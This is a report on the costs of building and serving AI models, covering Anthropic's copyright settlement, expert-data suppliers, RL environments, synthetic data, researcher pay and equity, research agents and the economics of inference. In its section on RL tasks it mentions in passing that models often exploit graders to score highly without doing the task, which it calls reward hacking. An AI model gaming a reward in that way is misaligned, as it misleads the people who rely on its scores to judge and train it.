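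The payment was for how Anthropic obtained the books. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) describes the conduct at issue as downloading, storing and copying pirated collections for use in training. Earlier in the case, Judge William Alsup held that AI companies may train on books they buy legally, according to JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026). Oderinwale and Kazlauskas note that the settlement requires Anthropic to delete the data, so the payment didn't give the company a dataset for future models.

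Buying one copy of each book at $20 would have cost just under $10 million, plus scanning costs, whereas licensing the same books at HarperCollins's rate would have cost $2.4 billion.

As with research that serves several models, there is no natural way to divide the $1.5 billion settlement among Anthropic's models. The total depends on the number of works on the settlement list, so it would be the same whether Anthropic had used a book in one model or ten. Outsiders don't know which versions of Claude were trained on which books. Charging the whole payment to the first model trained on the books would give that model a data bill three times the estimated cost of Grok 4's final training run. The payment belongs in Anthropic's total costs, but a newcomer that bought its own books wouldn't have to pay it.

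### Expert answers and preference labels

Post-training needs data that the web mostly lacks. Experts write good answers for the model to imitate, or compare two of its answers and label the better one. Developers usually buy this work from suppliers that recruit doctors, lawyers, programmers and other specialists.

Expert time is expensive. ForkLog reports that about 20 percent of the contractors at one supplier, Labelbox, earn more than $90 an hour and nearly 10 percent earn more than $120. If an expert spends two hours on an answer at $90 an hour, and the supplier pays out two thirds of what it charges, the developer pays $270 for that answer. DeepSeek reported $10,000 of chip time for all of V3's post-training, which would buy 37 such answers.

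The suppliers' revenues give a better idea of total spending. Mercor, a three-year-old company, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91 percent of it from developers of foundation models (large general-purpose models), according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. Handshake, a student recruitment platform, built a data business with about $1 billion in revenue in little more than a year (Huxiu, *Handshake AI业务一年从零增长至10亿美元收入，转型成AI训练数据服务商*, 2026). In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) put Surge's revenue at close to $1 billion a year and Scale AI's at over $1.4 billion in 2024, before Meta bought a stake in Scale AI and several other developers mostly stopped using it.

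Headlines often give annualised revenue, usually the latest month multiplied by twelve. Sacra estimates that Mercor's annualised revenue reached $2 billion in June 2026 and $3 billion by the end of October. These figures show how fast demand is growing, but they overstate what customers have paid so far. The June estimate implies that Mercor took in about $170 million that month, more than a quarter of its revenue for the first half of the year.

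The suppliers pay most of their revenue to the experts they hire as contractors. Mercor pays out about two thirds, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), and Handshake pays out 60 to 70 percent. The developer's cost is the supplier's full revenue, which already includes the experts' pay.

Supplier revenue excludes work developers do themselves. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI is building its own human data team and that xAI has advertised for "AI tutors" since its launch. Pay for such staff could easily appear under research labour, so an analyst combining the two categories needs to check for overlap. Some of the money suppliers receive also pays for evaluating models rather than training them.

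### Tasks and simulated environments

Reinforcement learning needs tasks that a computer can grade. A task consists of an instruction, such as "find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for these dates", and a grader, such as a program that checks the answer. The environment is the software in which the model works, such as a copy of a travel website.

Barber and Denain gathered prices from 18 people at developers and environment companies for an Epoch AI article. Most tasks cost $200 to $2,000, though a complex software task occasionally costs $20,000. A copy of a simple website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee put a good copy of a product like the messaging service Slack at around $300,000. Exclusive rights multiply the price by four or five.

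Much of the cost goes into quality control. Models often find ways to get a high score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking, and closing the loopholes takes many rounds of testing. Tasks also have to be neither too easy nor too hard, because a model learns nothing from a task that it always solves or always fails.

Developers can produce some coding tasks automatically, replacing labour with compute. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, a project that started with 450,000 proposed code changes from the website GitHub. A language model wrote installation instructions for the candidates that passed the first filters, and the system then ran each candidate's tests to check that the task worked. Only 21,336 tasks remained, less than 5 percent of the starting number. DeepSeek extracted 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub for its later model V3.2. Buying that many at $200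 to $2,000 each would have cost $5 million to $49 million, while V3's final training run cost $5.6 million.

A developer can use the same environment for several models. According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI has bought hundreds of website copies and reuses them, along with records of earlier models' attempts. But tasks become less useful as models improve. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said that a developer might discard a task once the model solves it about 70 percent of the time. An analyst could amortise the cost of a task much like that of a chip, over the period before the task becomes too easy.

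How do these prices compare with the computing done on each task? Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, assume that a model makes 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each:

> 64 × 500,000 tokens × $15 per million tokens = $480

They also assume that the developer uses each task five times, for a total of $2,400. Barber and Denain quote this as the compute spent per task, but it was a forecast for a year ahead and covers research runs as well as final ones. In August 2025, Erdil and colleagues were seeing attempts of about 100,000 tokens, and at that length a single run would cost $96.

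The $15 is what xAI charged customers for Grok 4's output. It is a fair measure of cost if the developer could otherwise have sold the chip time, but the direct cost can be much lower. Generating the same 32 million tokens with a model of V3's size would take about $13 of chip time, assuming 10 percent utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour. This figure excludes the cost of training on the attempts and most of the computation for attention, which would make very long attempts more expensive. Erdil and colleagues, whose company Mechanize sells such tasks, conclude that developers should spend thousands of dollars on each one to avoid wasting compute. The case for spending that much is considerably weaker if the compute costs tens of dollars.

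### Total spending on data

Estimates for the whole industry are rough. *Feeding the machine*, an article from December 2025, puts that year's spending on data at over $10 billion, mostly from about five companies, but warns that no good statistics exist. In mid-2026, willdepue's *A Stargate for Data* put payments to outside suppliers at about $7 billion a year. Because spending has been growing quickly, the two figures are compatible only if the earlier, higher one includes a lot of in-house work or licensing. The lower one looks plausible, as Mercor, Handshake and Surge together had annualised revenue of around $4 billion. *A Stargate for Data* also forecasts spending of more than $100 billion a year by 2030, which is much more speculative because it assumes that developers will come to invest in data on a similar scale to compute.

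ForkLog reports that OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion on experts and environments in 2025, rising to $8 billion by 2030. Yet PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* describes a $500 million forecast for acquiring training data, apparently in 2026, with lower spending later. The forecasts may cover different kinds of spending. If the smaller one includes only existing data, such as archives, OpenAI could be planning to license less and commission more.

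A billion dollars for experts and environments is about 5 percent of OpenAI's research and development costs for 2025, but it is large compared with the cost of the final training runs. If those runs used a tenth of R&D compute, as in 2024, and the $10.6 billion OpenAI paid Microsoft for research was all for computing, they also cost about $1 billion. Adding just the spending on experts and environments would then double an estimate for the year's models that counted only the final runs.

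Anthropic's spending may follow the same pattern. According to Barber and Denain, the company had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in the year from September 2025. Half of that, for six months, would be about 8 percent of the roughly $6 billion that Anthropic seems to have spent on R&D compute in the first half of 2026. If the development multiplier was between 4 and 10, it would be between a third and five sixths of the cost of the final runs. These shares are only an indication, because Anthropic may not have spent the amount it discussed.

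### Synthetic data

When a developer generates its own data, most of the cost is chip time. Suppose a model with *N* active parameters (those it uses for any one token) generates text, and the developer keeps a fraction *a* of the output, amounting to *T* tokens. Generation takes about two FLOP per active parameter per token, including the tokens in rejected samples:

> generation compute ≈ 2NT ÷ a

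Training a model with *M* active parameters once on the *T* tokens takes about 6*MT* FLOP. So

> generation compute ÷ training compute on the same tokens = N ÷ (3Ma)

| Active parameters, generator | Active parameters, trained model | Share kept | Generation ÷ training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 billion | 37 billion | 100% | 0.33 |
| 37 billion | 37 billion | 50% | 0.67 |
| 37 billion | 37 billion | 2% | 17 |
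| 37 billion | 3 billion | 50% | 8.2 |

Generating data can therefore take several times as much compute as training on it if a large model writes the data for a small one, or if a strict filter discards most of it. Keeping only 2 percent of attempts is realistic for hard tasks, since several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2 to 3 percent, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. If the developer saves successful attempts from reinforcement learning in its final run, though, that run's compute already includes the failed attempts.

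For a whole training run, the cost also depends on how much of the data is synthetic. Suppose a developer generates one trillion usable tokens with a model of V3's size, keeping half the output. This takes

> 2 × 37 billion × 1 trillion ÷ 0.5 ≈ 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP

or 4.5 percent of the compute for V3's pre-training. Generation tends to have low utilisation, so the share of the cost is higher. At 10 percent of the H800's peak speed it would take about 416,000 GPU-hours, or $830,000 at $2 an hour. That is 16 percent of the $5.3 million for V3's pre-training.

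The formula leaves out some of the compute. If the model rewrites existing documents, processing them takes a further two FLOP per parameter per token. Grading each sample with a second model of the same size adds a similar amount. On the other hand, the developer can use the finished data for several models, or train on it more than once. The developer can also pay to generate the text with another company's model instead of using its own compute. At Grok 4's price of $15 per million tokens, the two trillion tokens in the example would cost $30 million.

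A FLOP estimate for the final run includes the compute used to train on synthetic tokens but not the compute used to generate them. Olmo 3's project records, though detailed, also omit the compute used for generation, so its development multiplier of 5.6 is too low by an unknown amount.

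## Researchers' pay and the cost of AI research agents

Estimates of the cost of a training run exclude pay for the researchers and engineers who designed the model. Spending on R&D compute excludes it too, so an analyst who starts from a company's computing bill has to add labour separately. Developers rarely publish the figures needed to do this.

### People, time and pay

> staff cost = people × share of their working time × years × full annual cost per person

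The full annual cost of a researcher includes salary, benefits, the employer's taxes, and any shares the company grants. Cottier and colleagues took base salaries of around $150,000, multiplied them by 1.25 to 1.4 to cover taxes and benefits, and added equity worth $35,000 to $490,000 a year. Their median total is $330,000, and equity makes up about 40 percent of it.

If a hundred people each spend a fifth of their time on a model for a year and a half, they do 30 person-years of work. At $330,000 per person-year, including equity, that costs $9.9 million. Without equity, the cost is about $6 million. If the same people spend half their time on the model, the cost with equity is nearly $25 million.

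### The staff behind four models

Cottier and colleagues used this method for GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, Google's largest model of 2023. They started with the number of people credited in each model's paper, which was 25 for GPT-3, 284 for GPT-4 and 941 for Gemini Ultra. Because outsiders don't know how much time each person gave, Cottier's team assumed 5 to 80 percent of full-time work for the first three models, with a median of 20 percent. Google's list sorts people by role, so for Gemini Ultra they chose a different workload for each role. They counted the time from the first experiments to publication and compared the resulting staff cost with the cost of hardware and energy for all of development, including experiments.

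| Share of development cost | With equity | Without equity |
|---|---|---|
| Research staff | 29–49% | 19–33% |
| Computing hardware | 47–64% | 61–76% |
| Energy | 2–6% | 2–7% |

(One passage of the paper gives 21 percent instead of 19 as the lowest staff share without equity.)

Cottier and colleagues report that staff made up almost the same share of development costs for GPT-3 and GPT-4, although hardware costs rose from $4 million to $90 million. The number of contributors grew only half as fast as hardware costs, so the stable share seems to depend on GPT-4 having taken about twice as long to develop. At the median values, GPT-3 had the equivalent of five full-time people, who cost $1.65 million a year, or 29 percent of the total after one year. GPT-4 had 57, who cost $19 million a year. Their share would be 17 percent after one year and 29 percent after two. A longer development time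 is plausible, but it is a weak basis for a trend, and Cottier and colleagues warn against extrapolating from so few models.

Five full-time people also looks low for GPT-3, the largest language model of its day. The time each contributor gave is the weakest input in the method. The staff cost at the top of the assumed range is 16 times the cost at the bottom.

The 49 percent staff share is for Gemini Ultra, and Cottier and colleagues think it is unusually high. They suspect this is because the contributor list is long and Google's own chips cost little. The chips probably matter more than the contributors whose inclusion is most doubtful. They counted each of the 428 people in the lowest role as about 1 percent of a full-time worker, which adds up to only about four full-time workers. They valued one of Google's TPU v4 chips at about $5,200, while a GPU of equal performance would have cost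 about $12,100. Using the GPU price would lower the staff share to about 30 percent.

Another problem with contributor lists is that they record credit rather than time worked. One company may name everyone who reviewed a document, while another names only the core team. People who spent a year on an idea that failed may not be listed.

### What the shares are worth

Companies normally record share awards as an expense at their value on the day they are granted, spread over the years in which the employee earns them. If the share price later rises, the employee gains but the recorded expense stays the same. Cottier and colleagues warn that their pay figures may be especially unreliable for small, young companies, such as OpenAI in its early years, because their equity is hard to value.

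The date used to value the shares can greatly change the estimate. If the shares in the $330,000 package rise tenfold, the package is worth about $1.5 million and staff costs rise from 29 to 65 percent of the total, even though the work and the cash the company paid are the same.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) multiplies the shares behind Anthropic employees' options and restricted stock units by $83, the offer price in the company's November 2026 stock market listing. An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, and a restricted stock unit is a promise of a share. The result is $232.5 billion, or about $43.9 million for each of some 5,300 employees. Anthropic recorded $1.1 billion of share-based pay in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, it would take more than 50 years to record the full $232.5 billion.

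Most of the difference presumably comes from the rise in the share price since Anthropic made the grants. The $232.5 billion is also a gross figure, because about $147 billion of it is in options, whose holders have to pay the exercise price before they own the shares. The average isn't typical either. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million*, reports that at least 400 early hires will be worth $100 million or more.

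The value of researchers' shares when they were granted is a better measure of the cost of developing Claude than their later value, because it is what Anthropic gave up at the time to get the work done. The later gain came out of the other shareholders' stakes and exists only because the company did well. A competitor hiring the same people faces a cost closer to the later value, since it has to make up for any shares they would forfeit by leaving.

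Such competition explains the most extreme pay offers. According to *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026), total annual pay for sought-after AI specialists has reached seven figures. One researcher joined Meta for a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion, and left in September 2026 after only a year. Such an offer is a poor measure of cost because these packages usually consist mostly of shares that the employee earns over several years, and someone who leaves early normally loses the unearned shares. Meta may have paid far less than the reported figure, but the terms aren't public.

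### Staff and compute in company accounts

Company accounts remove the need to guess who worked on a model or for how long, because the payroll includes everyone. Anthropic's amended filing lists personnel costs of $1.7 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or $106,920 per employee per month, as Kabir reports. Averaged over the whole company, that is nearly $1.3 million per employee per year, almost four times the $330,000 that Cottier and colleagues used. The true average for the quarter was probably a little higher, because the calculation uses the headcount at the end of the quarter and Anthropic was still hiring.

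The Chinese news site DoNews divides the $1.7 billion into $1.1 billion of share-based pay and $0.6 billion of salaries, bonuses, benefits and payroll taxes. For the first half of the year, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) gives personnel costs of $3.152 billion. Compute and infrastructure cost far more in both periods.

| Anthropic, 2026 | First half | Third quarter |
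|---|---|---|
| Personnel | $3.152 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | $8.945 billion | $9.863 billion |
| Personnel as a share of the two | 26% | 15% |

Labour's share fell by more than two fifths within the year. The price of chips explains part of the fall, since Anthropic spent $5.0 billion of the third-quarter total on expensive short-term computing. But labour's share would have been only 19 percent even if that computing had cost half as much.

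These percentages aren't directly comparable with the 29 to 49 percent for the four earlier models, because Anthropic's personnel costs include salespeople and lawyers, and its compute includes serving customers. Research seems to have taken about $6 billion of the compute in the first half of 2026. If the entire payroll is compared with that amount, labour's share is 34 percent, which is an upper limit. If half of the payroll went to research staff, the share was 21 percent.

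Labour's share also depends on what counts as pay. In the third quarter, Anthropic recorded a further $2 billion for a programme that matches employees' donations to charity (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). This can't be part of the $1.7 billion, because it is larger. Anthropic treats it as a charitable contribution, but a promise to match donations is also a benefit that helps attract and keep staff. Counting it as pay would raise labour's share for the quarter from 15 to 27 percent.

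The company's adjusted results leave out both the donations and the share-based pay, which is why a quarter with an operating loss of $567 million also has an adjusted operating margin of 15 percent. An analyst who took labour costs from the adjusted figures would miss about two thirds of the payroll.

OpenAI's accounts are less helpful because the published figures don't separate staff from other costs. The company spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, of which $8.6 billion went to recipients other than Microsoft. Research staff therefore accounted for at most 45 percent of the total, and the $8.6 billion also had to cover data and any other computing suppliers. For 2024, subtracting the estimated $5 billion of R&D compute from research and development costs of $7.81 billion leaves at most 36 percent for staff. Because both percentages are upper limits, they don't show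 whether the staff share rose or fell.

Labour is almost certainly becoming a smaller part of the cost at Anthropic. DoNews reports that the company's headcount grew fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, or about 2.5 times per year, while Epoch AI estimates that its spending on compute grows 4 times per year. The cost of an average employee would have to rise by 60 percent every year for labour to keep its share. There isn't enough public data to tell whether labour's share is also falling in the rest of the industry. Spending on labour is still growing quickly in absolute terms, and Anthropic's personnel bill for one quarter is more than three times the estimated cost of Grok 4's final training run.

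### When agents do the research

A research agent is an AI model that works through a task on its own, for instance by writing code, running an experiment and deciding what to try next. The agent's work is inference, so when it takes over an engineer's work, some spending moves from salaries to computing. A company that runs its own models on its own or rented chips will probably record that spending as compute, and as research compute if the agent was doing research.

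This can mislead anyone who compares costs over time. Suppose agents replace half of a project's staff.

| | Without agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | $10 million | $10 million |
| Experiments | $20 million | $20 million |
| Agents' inference | $0 | $3 million |
| Staff | $10 million | $5 million |
| Total | $40 million | $38 million |
| Staff share | 25% | 13% |
| Development multiplier | 3.0 | 3.3 |

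The project has become cheaper, but its development multiplier has risen because it includes the cost of the agents and excluded the pay of the people they replaced. Staff's share of the project's cost has almost halved, although the experiments are the same. Replacing staff with agents may explain some of the fall in labour's share of costs at Anthropic. A company's R&D compute already includes its agents, so an analyst who adds a separate allowance for them would count them twice.

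Anthropic has published one figure for its own use of agents and other Claude tools, the monthly value of that use at the prices customers pay. Citing the company's original filing, Neely (2026) reports in *AI spend behaves like payroll (Anthropic)* that this value grew more than 250-fold between January and September 2026. In April it exceeded the month's personnel expense, excluding share-based pay. Neely stresses that the value is notional, since Anthropic doesn't pay itself retail prices.

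A rough calculation suggests that value may be far from the real cost. Growth of 250-fold in eight months means doubling about every month, so at a steady pace September's value would be about 32 times April's. Personnel costs without share-based pay were about $200 million a month in the third quarter. If they were only half that in April, internal use in September would have had a list value of at least $3.2 billion. Anthropic's entire compute and infrastructure expense averaged $3.3 billion a month in that quarter, including training and serving customers. Either most of the growth came before April or list prices are well above what the computing costs Anthropic, and probably both are true. The filing therefore doesn't establish that Claude now costs Anthropic more than its staff.

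Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) report the full cost of a much smaller research project in *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*. Agents wrote small neural networks by setting the parameters directly in code instead of training them. A fixed program scored each attempt, and the agent then revised it. Three Claude models made about 1,340 attempts each on 17 tasks, such as multiplication and judging the sentiment of a sentence. In a further search, a Google model made 600 attempts at a network that predicts activity in the visual part of the brain. All the paper's experiments cost about $17,500 at list prices.

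That is less than $4 per attempt, and the total also covers audits of the agents' work, other searches and an estimate for exploratory runs. Including the exploratory runs is good practice, for the same reason that a development multiplier includes ablations. An agent's provider also meters every request, so there is a record of what a failed idea cost, whereas payroll records don't show which week an engineer spent on one.

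The $17,500 cost of the agents doesn't include the nine authors' time. If each spent two weeks on the project, at about $200,000 a year without equity, their time cost around $70,000, four times as much as the agents. The $17,500 is also a poor guide to what agents cost a large developer, which pays its own computing costs instead of list prices and gives its agents far longer tasks.

The project needed few chips besides those running the agents, because its rules forbade training. Developing a language model does require training. One of SmolLM3's ablations took about 2.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or roughly $500 of H100 time at 30 percent utilisation and $2 an hour. If an agent set it up for $4, that would add less than 1 percent to the cost, and even $50 would add just 10 percent. A day of an engineer's time costs about $1,300 at the pay Cottier and colleagues assumed, and about $5,000 at Anthropic's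 current average. Once agents can reliably plan and launch such experiments, chips become the main cost of each experiment, and developers have good reason to run many more. Total spending on experiments may then rise even as each one gets cheaper.

So far agents have added to Anthropic's workforce more than they have replaced it, since the company kept hiring throughout the period. But Rijo quotes a passage from the amended filing in which Anthropic warns that it may "imminently" meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". If that happens, comparing the cost of new models with that of models from before 2026 will require adding together the costs of people and agents.

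### Know-how, failed ideas and free research

Some of the knowledge used to develop a model is never itemized as a cost. Engineers who have trained large models know things that nobody has written down, such as which warning signs in a training run they can ignore. The OPT team learned to choose restart points partly from the failures it experienced. A developer can acquire such knowledge by repeating the mistakes, which uses compute, or by hiring someone who has already made them. High pay offers therefore partly reflect the value of this knowledge, but nobody can separate it from the value of talent or of keeping a person away from a competitor. The developer also loses the knowledge if the employee leaves.

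The staff cost of failed ideas is easier to count for a whole company, because its payroll includes the people who worked on them, just as its R&D compute includes the experiments. An estimate for one model has the same joint-cost problem as with computing, and a contributor list can't solve it. The staff cost estimates for the four models are probably too low for this reason, although errors in the guesses about working time could easily be large enough to hide this.

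Research that others paid for is the hardest to value. The staff cost of OPT-175B, for example, leaves out the work OpenAI did to find the GPT-3 design that Meta largely copied. BLOOM had a grant of about €3 million, which Cottier and colleagues use as the total cost of the project's computing. If each of BLOOM's thousand or more researchers gave 5 percent of a year, at $200,000 a year without equity, their time was worth about $10 million, three times the grant. Universities and other employers presumably paid for most of that time, and some people may have worked for nothing.

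Agents rely on free research too. In the brain-prediction search by Mehta and colleagues, most of the improvement came in the first nine attempts, as the agents reconstructed a standard model of early vision that neuroscientists had developed over decades. The data came from scans of five people who looked at 25,052 images between them. The $17,500 doesn't include the cost of the scans or the earlier neuroscience research.

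None of this belongs in a developer's own costs, because the developer didn't pay for it. It does belong in an estimate of what society spent to make a model possible, but such an estimate has no obvious starting date. For example, the agents' network for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers uses a method that dates back to Euclid.

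## The cost of running models

Inference is running a model to produce output, and some models need a lot of computation to solve a hard problem. Developers run models during training as well as after development ends. Whether the cost of inference counts as a development cost therefore depends on what the output is for.

### Three uses of inference

Serving customers is a deployment cost. It grows with use, and a developer that never released its model would never pay it.

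Reinforcement learning needs inference too, because the model has to attempt a task before training can reward the attempt. Generating these attempts, which is called sampling, is a cost of developing the model, even though the chips do the same work as when the model answers a customer.

The third use is extra computation per question. A model can reason at length before answering, or make many attempts and pick one. If it can solve a problem only with this extra computation, the computation is part of the cost of reaching the capability, and this part recurs with each new problem.

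| Use of inference | Belongs to | In a training-run estimate? | In R&D compute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | deployment | no | no |
| Sampling in the final run | development | should be, but easy to miss | yes |
| Sampling in experiments | development | no | yes |
| Extra computation per question | reaching the capability, at each use | no | only for the developer's own tests and research |

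Synthetic data and research agents also run on inference, and R&D compute already includes both.

### When serving costs as much as training

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. Training one with *N* parameters on *D* tokens takes about 6*ND* FLOP. A third of that is the work of running the model forward, which is all that serving requires, so each served token takes about 2*N*. If the model serves *T* tokens in its lifetime, serving matches training when

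> 2NT = 6ND, so T = 3D

The number of parameters cancels out. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens,

> training: 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP
>
> serving: 2 × 70 billion = 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token
>
> 6.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ 1.4 × 10¹¹ = 45 trillion served tokens

Served tokens include both input and output tokens. A service handling a billion tokens a day would take 123 years to reach 45 trillion, while one handling a trillion a day would take 45 days.

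The largest developers are well past this point. Sacra puts Anthropic's usage-based revenue at $26.3 billion for the first nine months of 2026. If customers paid an average of $10 per million tokens, they used about 2,600 trillion tokens. That is nearly 60 times the 45 trillion in the example, although it covers several models and many of the tokens were probably repeated inputs that cost little to process.

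The rule compares serving with only the final training run. With a development multiplier of 4, the example model would have to serve 180 trillion tokens before serving had used as much computing as the model's entire development, including the final run.

### Corrections to the rule

In a sparse model such as DeepSeek-V3, *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token (37 billion), not the total (671 billion). The same *N* applies to training and serving, so serving still matches training compute after 3*D* tokens, or 44 trillion for V3. Using 37 billion for training and 671 billion for serving would wrongly give 2.4 trillion.

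Long contexts make each token more expensive. The 2*N* rule leaves out most of the work of attention, in which the model compares each new token with all the earlier ones. A typical 70-billion-parameter model has 80 layers and represents each token with 8,192 numbers per layer. Comparing a new token with one earlier token then takes about

> 4 × 80 × 8,192 ≈ 2.6 million FLOP

With 53,000 earlier tokens, attention takes as much computing as everything else combined. With 100,000, each token takes 2.9 times as much computing as the rule predicts. Many newer models use forms of attention that need less computing, so the correction is smaller for them.

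Ignoring caching, by contrast, can make an estimate too high. A provider can save the model's intermediate results for a piece of text and reuse them when the same text is sent again. Sacra notes that Anthropic charges less for reused inputs. Suppose an agent sends 100,000 tokens of code in its first request, and each of the next 19 requests repeats everything sent before and adds 1,000 new tokens. The requests contain about 2.2 million input tokens, but with perfect caching the model processes only 119,000 of them in full. An analyst who multiplied every billed token by 2*N* would overstate the computing by a factor of about 18, although the model must still compute attention from the new tokens to the cached ones.

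The last correction is for utilisation, which affects cost but not FLOP. A model generates its answer one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the parameters from memory. An H100 can read about 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, can generate at most about 48 tokens per second for a single user. The arithmetic for those tokens uses less than 1 percent of the chip's peak speed.

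Providers get around this by answering many users at once, so each pass through the parameters produces a token for every user in the batch. Larger batches lower the cost per token but make each user wait longer. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) models this trade-off and calculates the lowest cost per token at each speed. The same model can therefore cost quite different amounts to serve, depending on how fast customers want it to run. Sparse models need especially large batches, because different tokens use different parameters and the chips have to hold all the parameters.

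| Situation, for the 70-billion-parameter model | Served tokens that match training |
|---|---|
| Basic rule | 45 trillion |
| Average context of 100,000 tokens | 16 trillion |
| Utilisation of 10% in serving and 35% in training, compared by cost | 13 trillion |
| 90% of tokens cached | 450 trillion, including cached tokens |

(The last row ignores attention to the cached tokens.)

Agents usually combine long contexts, which raise the cost per token, with heavy caching, which lowers it, so the two effects partly cancel out. But an analyst who knows only how many tokens a company served can easily misjudge the cost by a factor of ten.

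### Training for expected use

A developer can make a model cheaper to serve by spending more on training. The starting point is DeepMind's "Chinchilla" scaling law of 2022, which predicts a model's loss from its parameters and training tokens:

> loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

*E* is the loss that no amount of training would remove, and the other constants come from experiments. More parameters or more tokens will reduce the loss, so many combinations of the two give the same quality. The combination that needs the least training compute has about 20 tokens per parameter, or 25 according to later work that *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites.

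This treats serving as free. Meta had already given cheaper serving as a reason for making its LLaMA models small, and Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, worked out how far a developer should go. They hold the loss fixed and find the combination of *N* and *D* that minimises

> 6ND + 2NT

In the paper's main example, a developer wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter Chinchilla model and expects to serve 2 trillion tokens. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on more data instead reduces the total compute for training and serving by 1.7 × 10²² FLOP, or 17 percent. The other figures in the comparison can be calculated from these using the 6*N* and 2*N* rules.

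| | 13 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 0.6 trillion | 1.3 trillion |
| Training | 4.8 × 10²² FLOP | 5.5 × 10²² FLOP |
| Serving 2 trillion tokens | 5.2 × 10²² FLOP | 2.8 × 10²² FLOP |
| Total | 10.0 × 10²² FLOP | 8.3 × 10²² FLOP |

The smaller model costs about 15 percent more to train and 46 percent less to serve. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) gives the general break-even point:

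> break-even tokens = extra training cost ÷ saving per served token

Here the smaller model takes an extra 0.7 × 10²² FLOP to train but saves 1.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token when run, so its total compute falls below the larger model's after roughly 600 billion tokens.

The effect grows with demand. Sardana and colleagues find that a developer serving 10 trillion tokens can cut total compute by 28 percent by replacing a 30-billion-parameter model with a 13.6-billion-parameter one trained on 2.84 times as much data. Training compute rises by 29 percent (13.6 ÷ 30 × 2.84 = 1.29), so the developer would look less efficient to anyone who considered only training-run estimates.

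*Foundations of the Scaling Law* calculates that Llama 3 8B was trained on about 1,875 tokens per parameter, or 15 trillion in total, far above the usual ratio of 20. At the usual ratio, the same 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP could have trained a model with about 77 billion parameters on 1.5 trillion tokens. The two models would have identical training-run estimates in FLOP. The larger one should perform better, but would need nearly ten times as much computing to serve each token.

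Sardana and colleagues tested whether models keep improving when developers train them for this long, using 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters. Loss was still falling at 10,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest size and at up to 1,000 for the others, but more slowly than a scaling law fitted only to ordinary ratios of tokens to parameters would predict. They calculated the savings in their examples with the original Chinchilla constants, so the savings are probably somewhat too high, especially for the most extreme ratios.

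The developer also has to guess demand before training starts. Total cost rises linearly with the number of tokens served, so the best choice between two given models depends only on expected demand. That is hard to forecast when a competitor may release a better model within months. If a small model attracts little use, the developer recovers little of what it spent on the extra training.

Higher serving costs can also cancel out savings in training. *There Is No Free Loop* (2026) tests models that run some of their layers more than once for each token. It compares a looped model of 0.8 billion parameters with an ordinary twin. After 5 billion tokens of further training, the twin would have needed 18 percent more tokens to match the looped model, but looping increased training FLOP per token by 16 percent and measured training time per token by 19 percent. Looping therefore roughly broke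 even in training but lost overall, because the twin could train a little longer for the same money and then serve every token more cheaply.

### Buying performance with inference

A developer can also spend more on each answer without changing the model. The simplest method is to make many attempts. If a model solves a problem on 10 percent of its attempts, 20 attempts give an 88 percent chance of at least one correct answer. If it succeeds on one attempt in 10,000, the chance is 0.2 percent. The extra attempts help only if there is a way to recognise the correct answer.

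*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion using a simplified mathematical model in which a reward function scores each candidate answer. Extra sampling beats extra training when the reward function is good and the task is easy enough, but its advantage shrinks as the task gets harder. This helps explain why mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the result, have benefited so much from extra inference.

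The standard estimates of how training compute trades off against inference compute come from a 2023 study by Villalobos and Atkinson, which Epoch AI published. They looked at several techniques, including overtraining and repeated sampling. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* quotes their rule of thumb that each technique can save around a factor of ten in compute, though they found too much variation to give a precise figure.

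Later summaries express the rate in different ways. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* states that a developer can cut training compute by a factor of 10 by using 10 to 100 times as much compute for inference. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* states that 10 times as much inference compute often helps as much as 3 to 10 times as much pre-training compute. Both describe the same exchange rate, and both rely on Villalobos and Atkinson, so neither independently confirms it.

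Whether using less compute for training and more for inference saves money depends on how many answers the developer needs. Training the 70-billion-parameter model with a tenth of the compute would save 5.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An ordinary answer of 1,000 tokens takes 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, and each answer would need 10 to 100 times as much. The extra inference would cancel the saving after between 400 million and 4.5 billion answers. The smaller training run would therefore save money for a research group with a few thousand hard problems, but not for a company with a popular chatbot.

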